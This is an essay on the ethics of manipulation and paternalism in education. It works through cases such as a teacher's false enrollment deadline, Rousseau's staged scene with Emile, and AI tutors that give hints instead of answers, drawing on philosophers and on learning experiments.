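Harm to the victim is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but the class did Lena no harm. If only harm made manipulation wrong, successfully manipulating someone for their own good would never be wrong, even pro tanto (in a way that other considerations could outweigh). Few if any people defend that view, according to the Encyclopedia. Showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongs them.

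The risk of harm is a better objection. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects on welfare grounds that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Those people usually know things that the manipulator doesn't. Mr. Hall knows about mathematics and careers, but he may not know that Lena looks after her brother in the evenings, or that she wants the time for music. He would have been more likely to find out if he had asked her why she wanted to stop. The objection is weaker when the question is which step in solving a quadratic Lena is missing, since the tutor probably knows that better than she does.

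Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Lena was mistaken about the number of places, but the mistake did her no harm. Noggle acknowledges in his Encyclopedia entry the worry that this explanation doesn't capture why people experience manipulation as a violation.

### Loss of autonomy

Lena might well feel violated if she found out, and a natural explanation is that Mr. Hall interfered with a decision that was hers to make. But she ended up with more autonomy. A defender of this explanation can reply that he reduced her autonomy for a week and increased it for years. On this view, an honest method would have been better because it would have avoided the week's loss, but the trick may still have been justified overall. This won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it overall.

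Sarah Buss (2005) challenges the link between manipulation and autonomy. She first argues that manipulators leave their victims a choice and usually rely on them to make it, as Mr. Hall relied on Lena to sign the form.

How much this proves depends on what autonomy is. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* distinguishes four senses, three of which matter here. *Agential* autonomy requires only that what a person does is a genuine action of hers, and Lena's signing up met that requirement. *Rational* autonomy is acting on what one believes to be the weightiest reasons. Lena had this too, because she believed places were scarce and acted on that belief. She would have lost it if Mr. Hall had nagged her until she signed up against her better judgment. *Personal* autonomy is governing one's conduct by one's most cherished values. It is less clear whether Lena had this, because she consulted her values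 but Mr. Hall had given her false information about what they required.

Buss's critics can reply that autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's chosen goals, and that false beliefs weaken this ability. This reply is plausible, but it makes autonomy depend partly on having accurate information, which nobody has in full.

Buss also argues that autonomous people don't reject all manipulation. Many people want romance to include some suspense, staging and concealment. Inon thinks this is especially true of education, since few learners would prefer a dry, entirely rational lesson to a captivating one. But someone who is happy to be captivated by a lesson hasn't agreed to false deadlines. Buss's critics can accept that romance and good lectures involve harmless manipulation and still object to Mr. Hall.

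### Using a person's own reasoning

According to Renzo, manipulation is wrong because it makes use of the victim's ability to reason. Mr. Hall needed Lena to conclude for herself that a scarce place was worth taking, and he arranged the facts so that she would. In Kant's terms, he used her as a mere means by using her capacity to decide things for herself.

Renzo objects to manipulating people even for their own sake, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If I manipulate you toward your own goal, I make your happiness my end, but I don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes.

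This seems to be the best explanation of what Mr. Hall did wrong, because it doesn't depend on how the class turned out. It is less convincing when the learner has chosen both the goal and the help. If Lena had told him in September to keep her in mathematics by any trick he liked, it would be odd to say that he was imposing his goal on her. Whether he wronged her would then depend on what she had authorized.

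### The terms of the relationship

Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), argues that when manipulation is objectionable, it is because the manipulator has set unfair terms of social exchange. She compares this to price-fixing. In one of her examples, a psychology class conditioned its behaviorist professor to leave his favorite corner of the room by controlling when he got approving looks. He could still stand where he liked, but his students had secretly set the terms for getting their approval. She finds the joke harmless but points out that people could misuse the method.

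People can also agree to terms that allow some manipulation. Greenspan thinks a teacher's role includes a license to motivate. For instance, a teacher might feign uncritical enthusiasm for a subject and ignore problems in it that would put off a beginner. Greenspan considers a strict condition under which manipulation is justified only if the person would endorse the means as well as the end. Students who later saw through the feigned enthusiasm would probably endorse the pretense.

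Such a license has limits. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses's crew ties him to the mast at his request, so that he can withstand the Sirens, and then mutinies. Ulysses gave the crew power over him to keep him from the Sirens, not to mutiny. Similarly, Lena accepts that Mr. Hall will try to make mathematics attractive, but she hasn't agreed to let him lie about enrollment.

One could test this by asking whether Lena's trust in him would survive learning how he got her to sign up. The test comes from Annette Baier, who says trust is appropriate if it would survive knowing what the trusted person is relying on. Even if Lena is glad she took the class, she might never believe his deadlines again.

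Greenspan shows that passing Baier's test isn't enough. Suppose a department wants to get rid of a female colleague without appearing to criticize her, so it appoints a woman known for her high standards to chair the tenure committee. The chair may see exactly what is going on, share the department's opinion of the colleague and be proud of her own standards, but still resent being used as a front.

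Greenspan leaves open what authority one person has to permit another to manipulate a third. This matters for tutoring because a parent or school often gives the tutor its role.

### Other rights

Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that there is any special wrong of manipulation. In her view it is wrong when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Her evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, she thinks, doing anything wrong:

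- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing safe until he makes risky, bad plays.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology.

Parmer replies that the police also don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up, yet locking people up is normally wrong. Tactics in sport and negotiation are morally controversial, and if they are permissible, the conventions of competition may explain why.

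Parmer also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights she relies on. In one of her cases, Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert says this violates Tom's right not to be misled, which Parmer calls ad hoc.

The same right would explain what was wrong with Mr. Hall's lie. But suppose he had only sighed and looked wounded whenever Lena mentioned dropping mathematics. It is hard to state a right that forbids this and still lets teachers show disappointment.

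Parmer's point about conventions supports Baron's combined view. Tutoring, like a contest, has conventions. Everyone knows that a tutor who asks what 2 times 3 is already has the answer. When a convention like this covers what a tutor does, the tutor needs no excuse. No convention covers Mr. Hall's false deadline, so it is justified only if it serves a good that outweighs the lie and he looked for an honest way to achieve that good. If the former student was available, his lie was probably wrong even though it turned out well.

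### Emile near Montmorency

Rousseau's tutor, who pretends to be lost on a walk with Emile, has a better excuse than Mr. Hall, because his deception also teaches the lesson. Emile has asked what use astronomy is, and Rousseau thinks a child should learn "not merely what is, but what is useful" (Owl Eyes translation).

Inon quotes the scene at length from Allan Bloom's 1979 translation. The day before, Emile and his tutor had noted that the forest lies north of Montmorency. Once they seem to be lost, the tutor looks worried and says he would cry too if he could eat his tears for lunch. Then he asks the time, which is noon, mentions yesterday's observation and lets Emile finish his sentences. Together they work out that the town must be south of the forest and that, since shadows point north at noon, they should walk in the opposite direction. Emile soon sees the town and cries, "Astronomy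 is good for something."

The tutor's questions are ordinary tutoring, but he is only pretending that he and Emile are in trouble. Emile comes to no lasting harm and works out the direction himself. On Renzo's view, neither fact excuses the pretense, because the tutor's plan depends on Emile's reasoning just as Mr. Hall's depended on Lena's.

The shadow method Emile learns is sound, and he could check it on any sunny day. But his conclusion that astronomy is useful rests partly on an emergency that never happened. The tutor could have proposed finding the way home by the sun as a game. Emile would have learned the same method, though perhaps without feeling that it could matter to him.

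Rousseau intended the secrecy. Elsewhere in Book III he says that the boy will need very little guidance, "and that little without his knowing it" (EdTech Books text). In Book II he remarks that there is "no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom". The psychologist B. F. Skinner quoted that passage approvingly in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), which argues for shaping behavior by design. Hostile critics, including the historian Lester Crocker, have seen the tutor's hidden control as a forerunner of totalitarian methods.

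Rousseau's own defense is that a child who learns from things avoids depending on other people's wills, which would be worse. This defense is weak in the Montmorency example because the tutor arranged the things the child learned from.

### Inon's three criteria

Inon wanted something that teachers could use without first settling these disputes. His framework applies only to benign manipulation, and it has three criteria.

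**Consequences.** The teacher should consider how well the method works in the short term, in the long term and in other settings, and what side effects it has. Inon complains that educational research often reports only the average effect. If a technique improves the results of 80% of students, a teacher also needs to know what happened to the other 20%. Medical researchers routinely look for side effects, but Inon finds no equivalent safety check in education.

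**Understanding.** This criterion applies to both the learner, who may end up with a false picture of her situation, and the teacher, who may lose information. Inon compares the teacher to someone who invents a persona on a dating site and so never learns what the other person would have thought of their real self. Similarly, a teacher who uses a competition to get pupils working may never find out whether the subject interested them. Inon thinks this is the real disrespect in manipulation, because the manipulator may respect the other person's ability to choose but not her knowledge, which might have corrected him.

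**Trust.** The manipulation should fit the norms of the relationship. Poker players expect bluffing, but many patients would feel betrayed if their doctor secretly gave them a placebo, even one that helped. Inon thinks teachers commit to truthfulness, goodwill and competence. At a minimum, this means they must not deceive without good cause, must not intentionally harm students or let them come to harm, and must be able to meet both requirements.

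A teacher who falls below that minimum has to justify doing so. So although Inon denies that manipulation in general needs justifying, his position on teachers who deceive is close to Baron's.

Inon offers the three criteria as a guide to what to look for, without a formula for combining them. He is sympathetic to moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't consist in applying general principles. He would begin with the relationship, because it determines what counts as a betrayal. The method must work to some minimal degree and must not have extreme side effects. If it hides something the person badly needs to know, that probably overrides everything else. Otherwise the teacher weighs the three criteria together, case by case.

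He leaves autonomy out because he thinks the concept has too many competing definitions to guide a teacher, and that the three criteria already cover whatever matters in it.

### Applying the criteria to Emile

The immediate consequences look good, because Emile has a method he can use and a reason to care about it. The long-term effects are harder to predict. The trick will probably work only once, and Emile might learn to suspect every walk, or to value astronomy only when he is hungry.

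Emile understands the shadow correctly, but he wrongly believes that he is in danger and that his tutor is lost too. The deception also keeps the tutor from learning whether Emile would have accepted a plain answer to his question. Nor does the tutor find out whether Emile shouted for joy because astronomy had proved useful or because he could now get lunch.

As for trust, the issue is whether the tutor had good cause to deceive Emile. Inon says that doctors should consider honest alternatives before prescribing a placebo, and by the same standard the tutor should have considered the game as an honest alternative. There is some justification for the deception if Emile would have played the game half-heartedly and forgotten it, but very little if he would have learned nearly as much from it.

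### Where the criteria give no answer

A teacher can't use the criteria to determine how much false belief is acceptable for a given amount of learning. Inon acknowledges that effects on understanding are hard to weigh against other outcomes. Suppose Emile would remember the method for ten years after the trick and for one year after the game. Two careful teachers could agree on every fact about the walk and still disagree about whether to stage it.

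The framework also assumes some agreement about what is good for the learner. Inon points out that people in liberal democracies disagree about the aims of education, and he uses this to argue against appealing to those aims to justify deceiving pupils. The same disagreement also makes it uncertain which manipulations count as benign. Mr. Hall's trick benefits Lena if wider career options matter most, but it may not if she would have been happier with her evenings free.

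In addition, the manipulator is the one who applies the test. A teacher who has misread a pupil will therefore misjudge the consequences of the manipulation, which may also hide the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Inon recognizes that teachers are fallible, but his remedy is mostly for them to reflect more.

The trust criterion requires the relationship to have norms that the manipulator didn't invent. Patients know roughly what to expect from doctors, but Emile has had one tutor for almost his whole life, and that tutor formed his expectations. People have only recently begun learning from AI tutors, so they also have few settled expectations.

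Finally, Inon intends the criteria for judging individual acts, while Rousseau's critics object to the whole upbringing. Each staged event might meet the criteria, and Emile could still grow up having rarely met a situation his tutor hadn't arranged. An AI tutor that chose every problem a pupil saw for years would raise the same difficulty, even if each choice was a good one.

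## How consent, age and future autonomy change what a tutor may do

Three people ask an AI tutor for an answer, and it gives each of them a hint instead. Daniel and Ruth, both adults, ask for 15% of 2,340. Daniel is studying for a bookkeeping exam, and on Monday he told the tutor to drill him and never give him answers. Ruth needs the number for a tax form due today. Lena, whose school enrolled her with the same tutor, asks it to solve a quadratic equation.

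Unlike Daniel, who asked for this, Ruth can complain. She never set out to learn percentages, and the tutor is making her learn them anyway, presumably because it would be good for her. This is *paternalism*, which means overriding or getting round a person's choice for that person's own good. Lena didn't ask for hints either, yet few teachers would say the tutor has wronged her.

On almost every account a plain hint isn't manipulation, so the difference between the verdicts comes from what each learner has agreed to or, in Lena's case, from what takes the place of agreement. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that nobody may interfere with people merely for their own benefit. This principle protects Ruth, but Mill applied it only to people "of ripe years", and Lena is 15.

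### Consent in advance

Consent normally has to be informed, which is difficult in education. According to the blog post *Manipulation in Education* (idiolect, 2009), learners by definition can't fully appreciate what they are about to learn, what it is worth or how it will change them. For example, someone who signs up for a philosophy course doesn't know how it will affect her convictions.

This is less of a problem when someone consents to a method. Daniel can understand "hints only" before he knows any bookkeeping, and so could Lena. A tutor can therefore get informed consent to how it teaches, even if nobody can give informed consent to all the effects the teaching will have on them. Daniel's consent covers only the hints he agreed to, so the tutor still may not invent a deadline to keep him working.

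Suppose Daniel types "just tell me" at 11 on Thursday night. On Monday he foresaw evenings like this, and a tutor that gives in at the first request is no use to him. But he may now have a reason he didn't have on Monday. Perhaps the exam has moved, or he has worked out the answer and wants to check it. The tutor usually can't tell whether he has a new reason or is tired.

Ulysses' crew had good reason to ignore his later orders, because untying him could have killed him. Daniel would lose only one practice question, so it seems right for the tutor to remind him once of what he asked for and then do as he says. If he wants a stricter rule, he can set one on Monday, such as having any change take effect the next morning.

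### What a learner would have agreed to

Ruth and Lena did not consent in advance, but one could argue that they would have agreed if they had thought about it properly. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, whom they can't ask. A tutor has much less excuse for guessing, because it can ask the learner during the conversation.

Whether a learner would hypothetically consent also depends on how far we idealize her. Lena, with homework to finish tonight, would say no to hints. A fully informed Lena who cared as much about next year as about this evening would probably say yes. But that Lena would agree to whatever is good for her, so her agreement adds nothing to the claim that hints are good for her. The same reasoning would apply to Ruth, since a sufficiently far-sighted Ruth might want to understand percentages. If Ruth's actual refusal counts for anything, hypothetical consent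 can't explain why the tutor may treat Lena differently.

It has a more modest use in filling gaps. If Daniel gets stuck on something his instructions didn't cover, the tutor can use what he said on Monday to infer what he would want.

### Approval afterwards

Perhaps the consent that matters is consent given afterward. The philosopher Eric Chwang credits Dworkin with first suggesting this, in a brief remark about parents, and Rosemary Carter with developing it in a 1977 article. Dworkin compares parental paternalism to a wager. Parents who restrict a child bet that she will eventually see they were right, so what counts is "what the child will come to welcome". *The Duty Against Paternalism* defends a strict version, in which we need consent to intervene even in a child's life, but the consent may come after the intervention.

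This suits education, because many adults are glad that someone made them practice. It also distinguishes Lena from Ruth, who probably won't be grateful next week that she had to work out 351 by herself.

One difficulty is that the tutor has to act tonight, before Lena has approved of anything. If she ends up hating algebra all her life, it would be strange if that made tonight's hint wrong, since the tutor had no way of knowing. If a reasonable expectation that she will approve is enough, then the hint is justified by the tutor's evidence about what will be good for her, and her later approval is only a sign that the evidence was sound.

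A worse difficulty is that steering can produce the approval that people later cite to justify it. In *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, John Tillson (2018) imagines a conversion pill that instantly gives people the beliefs, attitudes and projects you want them to have. He thinks British agents would have been justified in slipping it to leading Nazis to prevent the Second World War. The Nazis would have been grateful afterwards, but presumably their gratitude isn't what would have justified giving them the pill, since it would have shown only that the pill worked.

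Tutoring is slower and weaker than a pill, but a tutor that praises Lena's persistence for years may help make her someone who values persistence and is grateful to the tutor. We can't dismiss her approval just because the teaching caused it, or we would also have to dismiss every literate adult's approval of having learned to read. The weight of her approval depends on how the teaching caused it. Someone who can read knows what she gets out of reading, and she would still value it if she found out that her teacher had bribed her with sweets. Lena's approval is better evidence that the steering was legitimate if she still approves after learning how the tutor steered her, and if she could have come to the opposite view. It is also better evidence if learners who gave up on the tutor, whom nobody is likely to ask, can see the point of what it did.

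In *Religious influence and its protection*, a response to Tillson, Lewin (2024) asks educators to influence a learner while protecting her from that influence. A mathematics tutor does this when it teaches Lena to check a factorization by multiplying the factors out, because she can then catch the tutor's own mistakes.

### What children can claim

Consent doesn't fully explain Lena's case, so we might start instead from what people owe to children. Tillson (2021), in *Wrongful Influence in Educational Contexts*, argues that we can't say when manipulation, deception or indoctrination wrongs a child until we know what claims children have about how others influence them, and against whom. He grounds these claims in three weighty interests that all children share equally:

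- their wellbeing
- their *prospective autonomy*, meaning their ability to govern their own lives later on
- being regarded with equal concern and respect.

Children have moral claims about both what they learn and how they are taught. Other people have duties to enable them to know important things and develop important skills. Indoctrination is a wrong way to teach them because it harms them by threatening their capacity to reason soundly, and disrespects them by taking away chances to judge and choose in response to evidence.

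On this account, a tutor can also wrong Lena by steering her too little. If the tutor keeps her from learning to reason with algebra by handing over answers, it may deny her something she is owed. Ruth has no similar claim to be taught percentages while she fills in a form.

Someone might reply that Lena's strongest claim is to be left alone to become whoever she would have become. Tillson (2018) addresses this view by considering whether all *formative* influence is wrong, meaning influence that changes pupils' beliefs, desires and other lasting dispositions rather than just what they do. He notes that children whom no adult influenced would die or, at best, grow up feral. He recognizes that this doesn't settle the matter, because adults could still try to influence children as little as possible.

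Tillson argues mainly against the idea that each child has a natural path that influence can only spoil. Michelangelo wrote that the sculptor merely frees a figure already in the marble, but the same block contains many other figures. A natural path can also be a bad one. Tillson borrows Ken Robinson's example that children have a natural talent for picking pockets. Even if each child did have a perfect adult form inside her, it is far from obvious that she would reach it without anyone encouraging or discouraging her.

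A more moderate opponent would let teachers describe the options but never recommend one. Tillson finds this too timid. A science teacher who presents the theory of the four humors as no less credible than modern medicine leaves pupils to repeat mistakes that other people have already corrected. His argument succeeds against a blanket ban on formative influence but doesn't settle which influences are acceptable. He also holds that a child's genes don't fix one ideal future for her, so a tutor can't justify steering Lena by claiming to know what she is meant to be.

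The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future offers some guidance. Some rights depend on an adult's ability to make choices, so a child can't exercise them yet. Feinberg calls these *rights-in-trust*, and in a passage quoted in *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* he says that others can violate them "in advance". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats his example that cutting off a child's legs violates her future right to walk. Feinberg wants an impartial court to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

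Lena loses opportunities if she leaves school unable to do algebra, so the right supports some pressure on her to learn it. It also counts against a tutor that notices she is quick at statistics and quietly stops offering her anything else. But nobody can keep every option open, because time spent on quadratics can't be spent on the piano. The right also provides little guidance about methods. Mr. Hall's lie left Lena with more options, so we need something like Tillson's claims about means to explain what he did wrong.

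### How much difference childhood makes

In 2003 Marcia Baron suggested that an influence that would be manipulation if used on an adult is sometimes not manipulation if used on a child. She thought several aims could justify such influence, including the child's long-term good and other people's sanity. But she held that terrifying children into behaving is almost always unacceptable, and that lying to them is more dubious than withholding information or playing on their sympathy. At the time, Baron treated wrongness as part of what "manipulation" means, but she had given up that view by 2014.

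Inon tests her suggestion with the example of Jane, who brings home a bag of sweets and doesn't tell her child or her partner, because both eat too many. On Baron's view, Jane manipulates her partner but not her child, although she did the same thing to both. Inon finds this odd. The benefit to the child's teeth can't explain the difference, because the partner's teeth matter too.

Inon also rejects the usual explanation, that children lack autonomy. Philosophers such as Tamar Schapiro think autonomy requires acting on principles that express a stable self. Children mostly fail this test, but so does an adult who picks greasy chips without thinking. Amy Mullin requires only some self-control, fairly steady cares and an ability to imagine alternatives, which even young children sometimes have. So neither standard separates all adults from all children. Inon adds that adults often treat children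 as responsible before they are, because this is how children learn to be responsible.

Inon's own explanation is that children know less. He borrows a thought experiment from Anca Gheaus about adult refugees from a remote culture, who reason well but have never seen traffic or machines. We would protect them because they don't understand their surroundings. Inon thinks this also explains why England holds children criminally responsible at 10 but doesn't let them vote until 18, since basic right and wrong are easier to grasp than rival party programs. His other explanation is that parents usually care about their child, know her well and are there to hear her when she objects.

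If Inon is right, how much a tutor may steer a learner depends on what is being decided. The tutor may choose Lena's next step in factoring, but it should listen to her about when to stop. The same applies to adults. Baron arranges the readings in her university courses to dislodge her students' assumptions, without telling them.

In *Special Agents*, Noggle gives a reason to doubt that knowledge alone explains parents' authority over their children. Many adolescents reason better than some adults, and some know more, yet most of us think their parents still have considerable authority over them. Noggle points out that children's deepest concerns are still changing. An adult has stopped wanting things she once desperately wanted, and that experience gives her some distance from her present wishes. A child hasn't had enough of this experience to see how much she will change.

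This explains why Lena's "I'll never need algebra" carries less weight than the same words from Ruth. It is a reason to keep Lena's options open, but it hardly shows that an adult may override her about tonight's homework whenever he likes. Her tutor needs only the narrower permission that Inon's view supports, which is to lead on mathematics and defer to her on much else.

### Whether a school can pass its authority to a product

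Lena didn't choose her tutor and can't dismiss it. Noggle uses facts like these to show why parents aren't simply trustees. Like parents, doctors and lawyers have a duty to serve someone's interests and some discretion about how to do it. But a patient may ignore the doctor's orders or find another doctor, whereas a child must normally obey and can't leave. An AI tutor is like a doctor for Daniel and Ruth, but more like a parent for Lena, because the school has put its authority behind it.

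Puolimatka (2001), in *Educational Authority and Manipulation*, argues that educational authority stands in for a capacity the child will acquire as she matures, and that it must serve her good rather than the interests of whoever holds it. He separates *epistemic* authority, which comes from knowing the subject, from *deontic* authority, which is the right to give orders. An AI tutor that is good at algebra may have epistemic authority, but it can get deontic authority only from someone who already has it.

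A school may set homework and insist that pupils work through it themselves, so it can presumably let a tutor withhold answers. But it can't give the tutor's company a permission it doesn't have itself, such as permission to frighten pupils into buying things. It is harder to say whether a school can license a mild deception that a good teacher might get away with. On Inon's view, parents are excused partly because they know the child and notice when she objects. A school can't transfer that knowledge and attention by signing a contract.

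Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education in the Age of AI*, report on a workshop of researchers in Germany. They write that because AI isn't a moral agent, designers, developers and educators are responsible for building ethical norms into it. They also worry that parents may lose some of their influence when AI takes over homework help.

Often nobody has given the AI authority over the learner, since most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots. If Lena opened one on her own phone, it would have no authority over her and, like a knowledgeable neighbor, couldn't make her stay. It would still have whatever reason the neighbor has for not doing a child's homework.

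Puolimatka thinks that those who have authority should use it openly. In an example he takes from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, the old-fashioned teacher tells John to do something or face punishment, while the modern one says, "I am sure you'll like to do this." If John doesn't like it, he now has to worry that something is wrong with him. Puolimatka argues that teachers turn to such hidden pressure because their culture has stopped believing in objective values, without which nobody can justify authority. He bases this causal claim on theories, mainly those of Fromm, Alasdair MacIntyre and Michel Foucault, and a school could openly require algebra without holding any view about objective values. His point about openness still holds. Lena knows whom to argue with if the tutor says, "Your teacher has set this to hints only," but not if it cheerfully changes the subject each time she asks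 for the answer.

### Feeling in control and learning more

Psychologists and philosophers use the word *autonomy* differently. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, define autonomy as the experience of owning and controlling one's actions. They count it as a basic psychological need, along with competence and relatedness, and hold that meeting it helps people make a motivation their own. Philosophers mean actually governing oneself, and a person can be wrong about whether she is doing so. For example, Emile felt free on his walk near Montmorency, though his tutor had planned all of it.

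*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a July paper on AI in education, warns that AI tools can feel empowering while making learners dependent on them. It also cites work by Garvin Brod, who argues that to have agency, a learner needs both choices and the ability to make good decisions and carry them out. It reports that students with moderate agency learned more than students with none or a lot.

Taub, Sawyer and colleagues (2020) report this last finding in *The agency effect*. They randomly assigned 138 college students to three versions of Crystal Island, a game in which the player investigates a disease outbreak at a research station. In the high-agency version, students went where they liked. In the low-agency version, they had to visit the buildings in a fixed order, reading every book and talking to every character before moving on, and could move around freely only afterward. The no-agency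 group watched a 91-minute video of an expert playing. All the students took a 21-question microbiology test before and after. *Gain* in the table is the average share of the possible improvement that students achieved.

| Version | Students | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agency | 68 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 0.255 |
| Low agency | 38 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 0.345 |
| No agency | 32 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 0.154 |

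Only the difference between low and no agency is statistically clear (p < 0.01, a large effect of 0.76 standard deviations). The advantage of low over high agency was smaller (0.35) and missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.082), which *AIED's Unfinished Mission* doesn't mention. It had passed that threshold in an earlier analysis of 105 students. *The Effects of Autonomy on Emotions and Learning in Game-Based Learning Environments* also reports the best results for partial agency, among 96 students, but they were playing the same game. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, described by Taub and colleagues, fifth and sixth graders who could choose the order of their mathematics games learned about as much as those with less choice, though they mostly chose similar paths.

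The game made the low-agency students read everything, and the test was on what they had read. That, rather than having less choice, may be what helped them. But once they were free to move around, they submitted diagnoses at twice the rate of the high-agency students, which Taub and colleagues interpret as guessing and checking. The students were paid adults, and the test came straight after the game, so the study provides little evidence about what a 15-year-old remembers a month later. It does give a tutor some reason to make sure that learners cover the material before leaving them to explore.

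The low-agency and high-agency students were about equally interested in the game, while those who watched the video were much less interested. Taub and colleagues suggest that the restrictions may not have bothered the low-agency students because they didn't know a freer version existed. If so, a tutor could keep Lena feeling in control by hiding the choices it has taken away, and her contentment would be poor evidence that she was governing herself.

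## Withholding the answer

Lena has asked for the solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and her tutor has replied by asking which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5. Almost no account of manipulation objects to this. Still, a refusal can waste her time or override a choice that belongs to her, so the tutor needs a case for it. The usual case goes like this:

1. Lena's goal is to solve quadratics without help.
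2. Effort on a hard step builds that ability better than reading the solution does.
3. Learners misjudge this, so they ask for the solution when a hint would serve them better.
4. Lena accepts the goal, and she can leave the tutor or override it.
5. So the tutor may refuse her the answer and give her a hint.

The claim about Lena's goal is easy to accept the night before a test. It is less obvious in the long run, since any chatbot can now factor a quadratic for her. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that people still need their own skills because AI makes mistakes and its users have to check its work. That reason has weakened for school algebra, where current models rarely make mistakes. A better reason is that Lena will be expected to factor without stopping to ask in later mathematics. The argument does not apply to someone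 who only needs a number today, like Ruth with her tax form, because its premise about the person's goal is false.

### When effort beats reading the solution

Much of the evidence that effort helps people learn comes from research on memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students spend four sessions reading a short passage. Others read it for one session and spent the next three trying to recall it. Five minutes later, the readers remembered 83% of the ideas and the students who had practiced recall remembered 71%. A week later, the readers remembered 40% and the recall group 61%. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions like recall practice *desirable difficulties* because they hurt performance during practice but improve it later. In his view, a difficulty is desirable only if the learner knows enough to overcome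 it.

In Manu Kapur's research on *productive failure*, students tackle problems before anyone has taught them the method, and they usually fail. A teacher then explains the method, and in many of the studies these students understand it better than students who heard the explanation first. This is a reason for the tutor to let Lena try before explaining anything, but not to keep refusing her, because Kapur's students always get the explanation in the end.

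Some of the best evidence against withholding the answer comes from algebra. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave some students worked solutions to study and had others solve the same sort of problems themselves. The students with the worked solutions spent less time and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, although the benefit didn't carry over to problems of a different kind. Sweller's explanation is that a beginner looking for a solution has to keep so much in mind that little attention is left for the method. The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners improve and can reverse.

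Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who build tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named the problem of deciding how much help to give the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help leaves the learner with nothing to work out, while too little leaves her stuck or practicing mistakes. The right amount depends on what she already knows, which the tutor has to estimate from a few typed lines.

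If Lena has factored ten equations this week, the question about two numbers is probably all she needs. If she has never seen one factored, the question will only puzzle her. The tutor can then show her how to factor a different equation, x² − 7x + 12 = 0, while still withholding the answer to hers. It can point out that 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and add up to 7, write (x − 3)(x − 4), and send her back to her own problem. So the research on worked examples is a reason to give beginners explanations, but a much weaker reason to give them the answer to the exercise in front of them. Pisan's programming tutor similarly allows more help to students who have mastered less.

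### What learners can tell about their own learning

In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught Harvard physics students the same material through either polished lectures or problems they had to work on in class. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test but felt that they had learned less. Roediger and Karpicke's readers made a similar mistake when they expected to remember more than the students who had practiced recall. A clear explanation is easy to follow, and learners can naturally mistake that ease for understanding.

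Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) report newer evidence in *Turning Errors into Successes* that only partly fits this picture. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three more fencing problems as practice. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a prewritten explanation, and a third got that explanation plus, after a mistake, an AI's account of what had gone wrong. The last group chatted with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked questions.

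People who got personalized explanations rated the feedback 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, while those who saw only the correct equation rated it 4.2. On test questions close to the practice problems, the two groups scored 42% and 41%, respectively. The explanations seem to have felt more useful than they were. The group whose tutor withheld the answer scored highest, at 54%. They also gave the highest ratings of their own learning and reported less frustration than the people who read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questioning would feel burdensome and bring no benefit. Perhaps effort feels like failure mainly when it doesn't lead to the answer, and this tutor coached people to the correct equation after 64% of their errors.

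Learners' impressions of what helps them are unreliable, but they don't always err in a way that supports withholding the answer. If learners misjudge what helps them, a tutor can try telling them what does. Deslauriers and colleagues recommended that teachers explain the value of effort early in a course.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested something close to this at a Chilean university, where about 300 econometrics students had access to a custom version of ChatGPT. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students got messages encouraging them to use it. More of them did, but their scores didn't change. Before the final, a new random half got three emails about *how* to use it, which told them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, have it generate practice questions, and check its answers. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and their chance of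 passing rose by 12 percentage points. The gains came on questions that required written reasoning, not on multiple choice.

These students received three emails of honest advice, and nobody refused them anything. They were adults with an important exam coming, which must have made the advice easier to take. A 15-year-old may well ignore the same emails late in the evening. Still, the advice got results in the same range as tutors that withhold answers, so a tutor that hasn't tried honest advice is less justified in refusing to answer.

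### Trials with exercises to solve

In the best-known trial of an AI tutor that withholds answers, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey mathematics practice with one of two GPT-4-era chatbots or with none. "GPT Base" behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions to give hints and protect learning. Practice grades rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had a chatbot, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as that control group.

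This trial showed that an unrestricted chatbot did harm and that a more careful one mostly avoided it. Students with GPT Tutor practiced far more successfully than the control group but ended up performing about the same. The trial therefore doesn't prove that withholding works, although people often cite it as proof.

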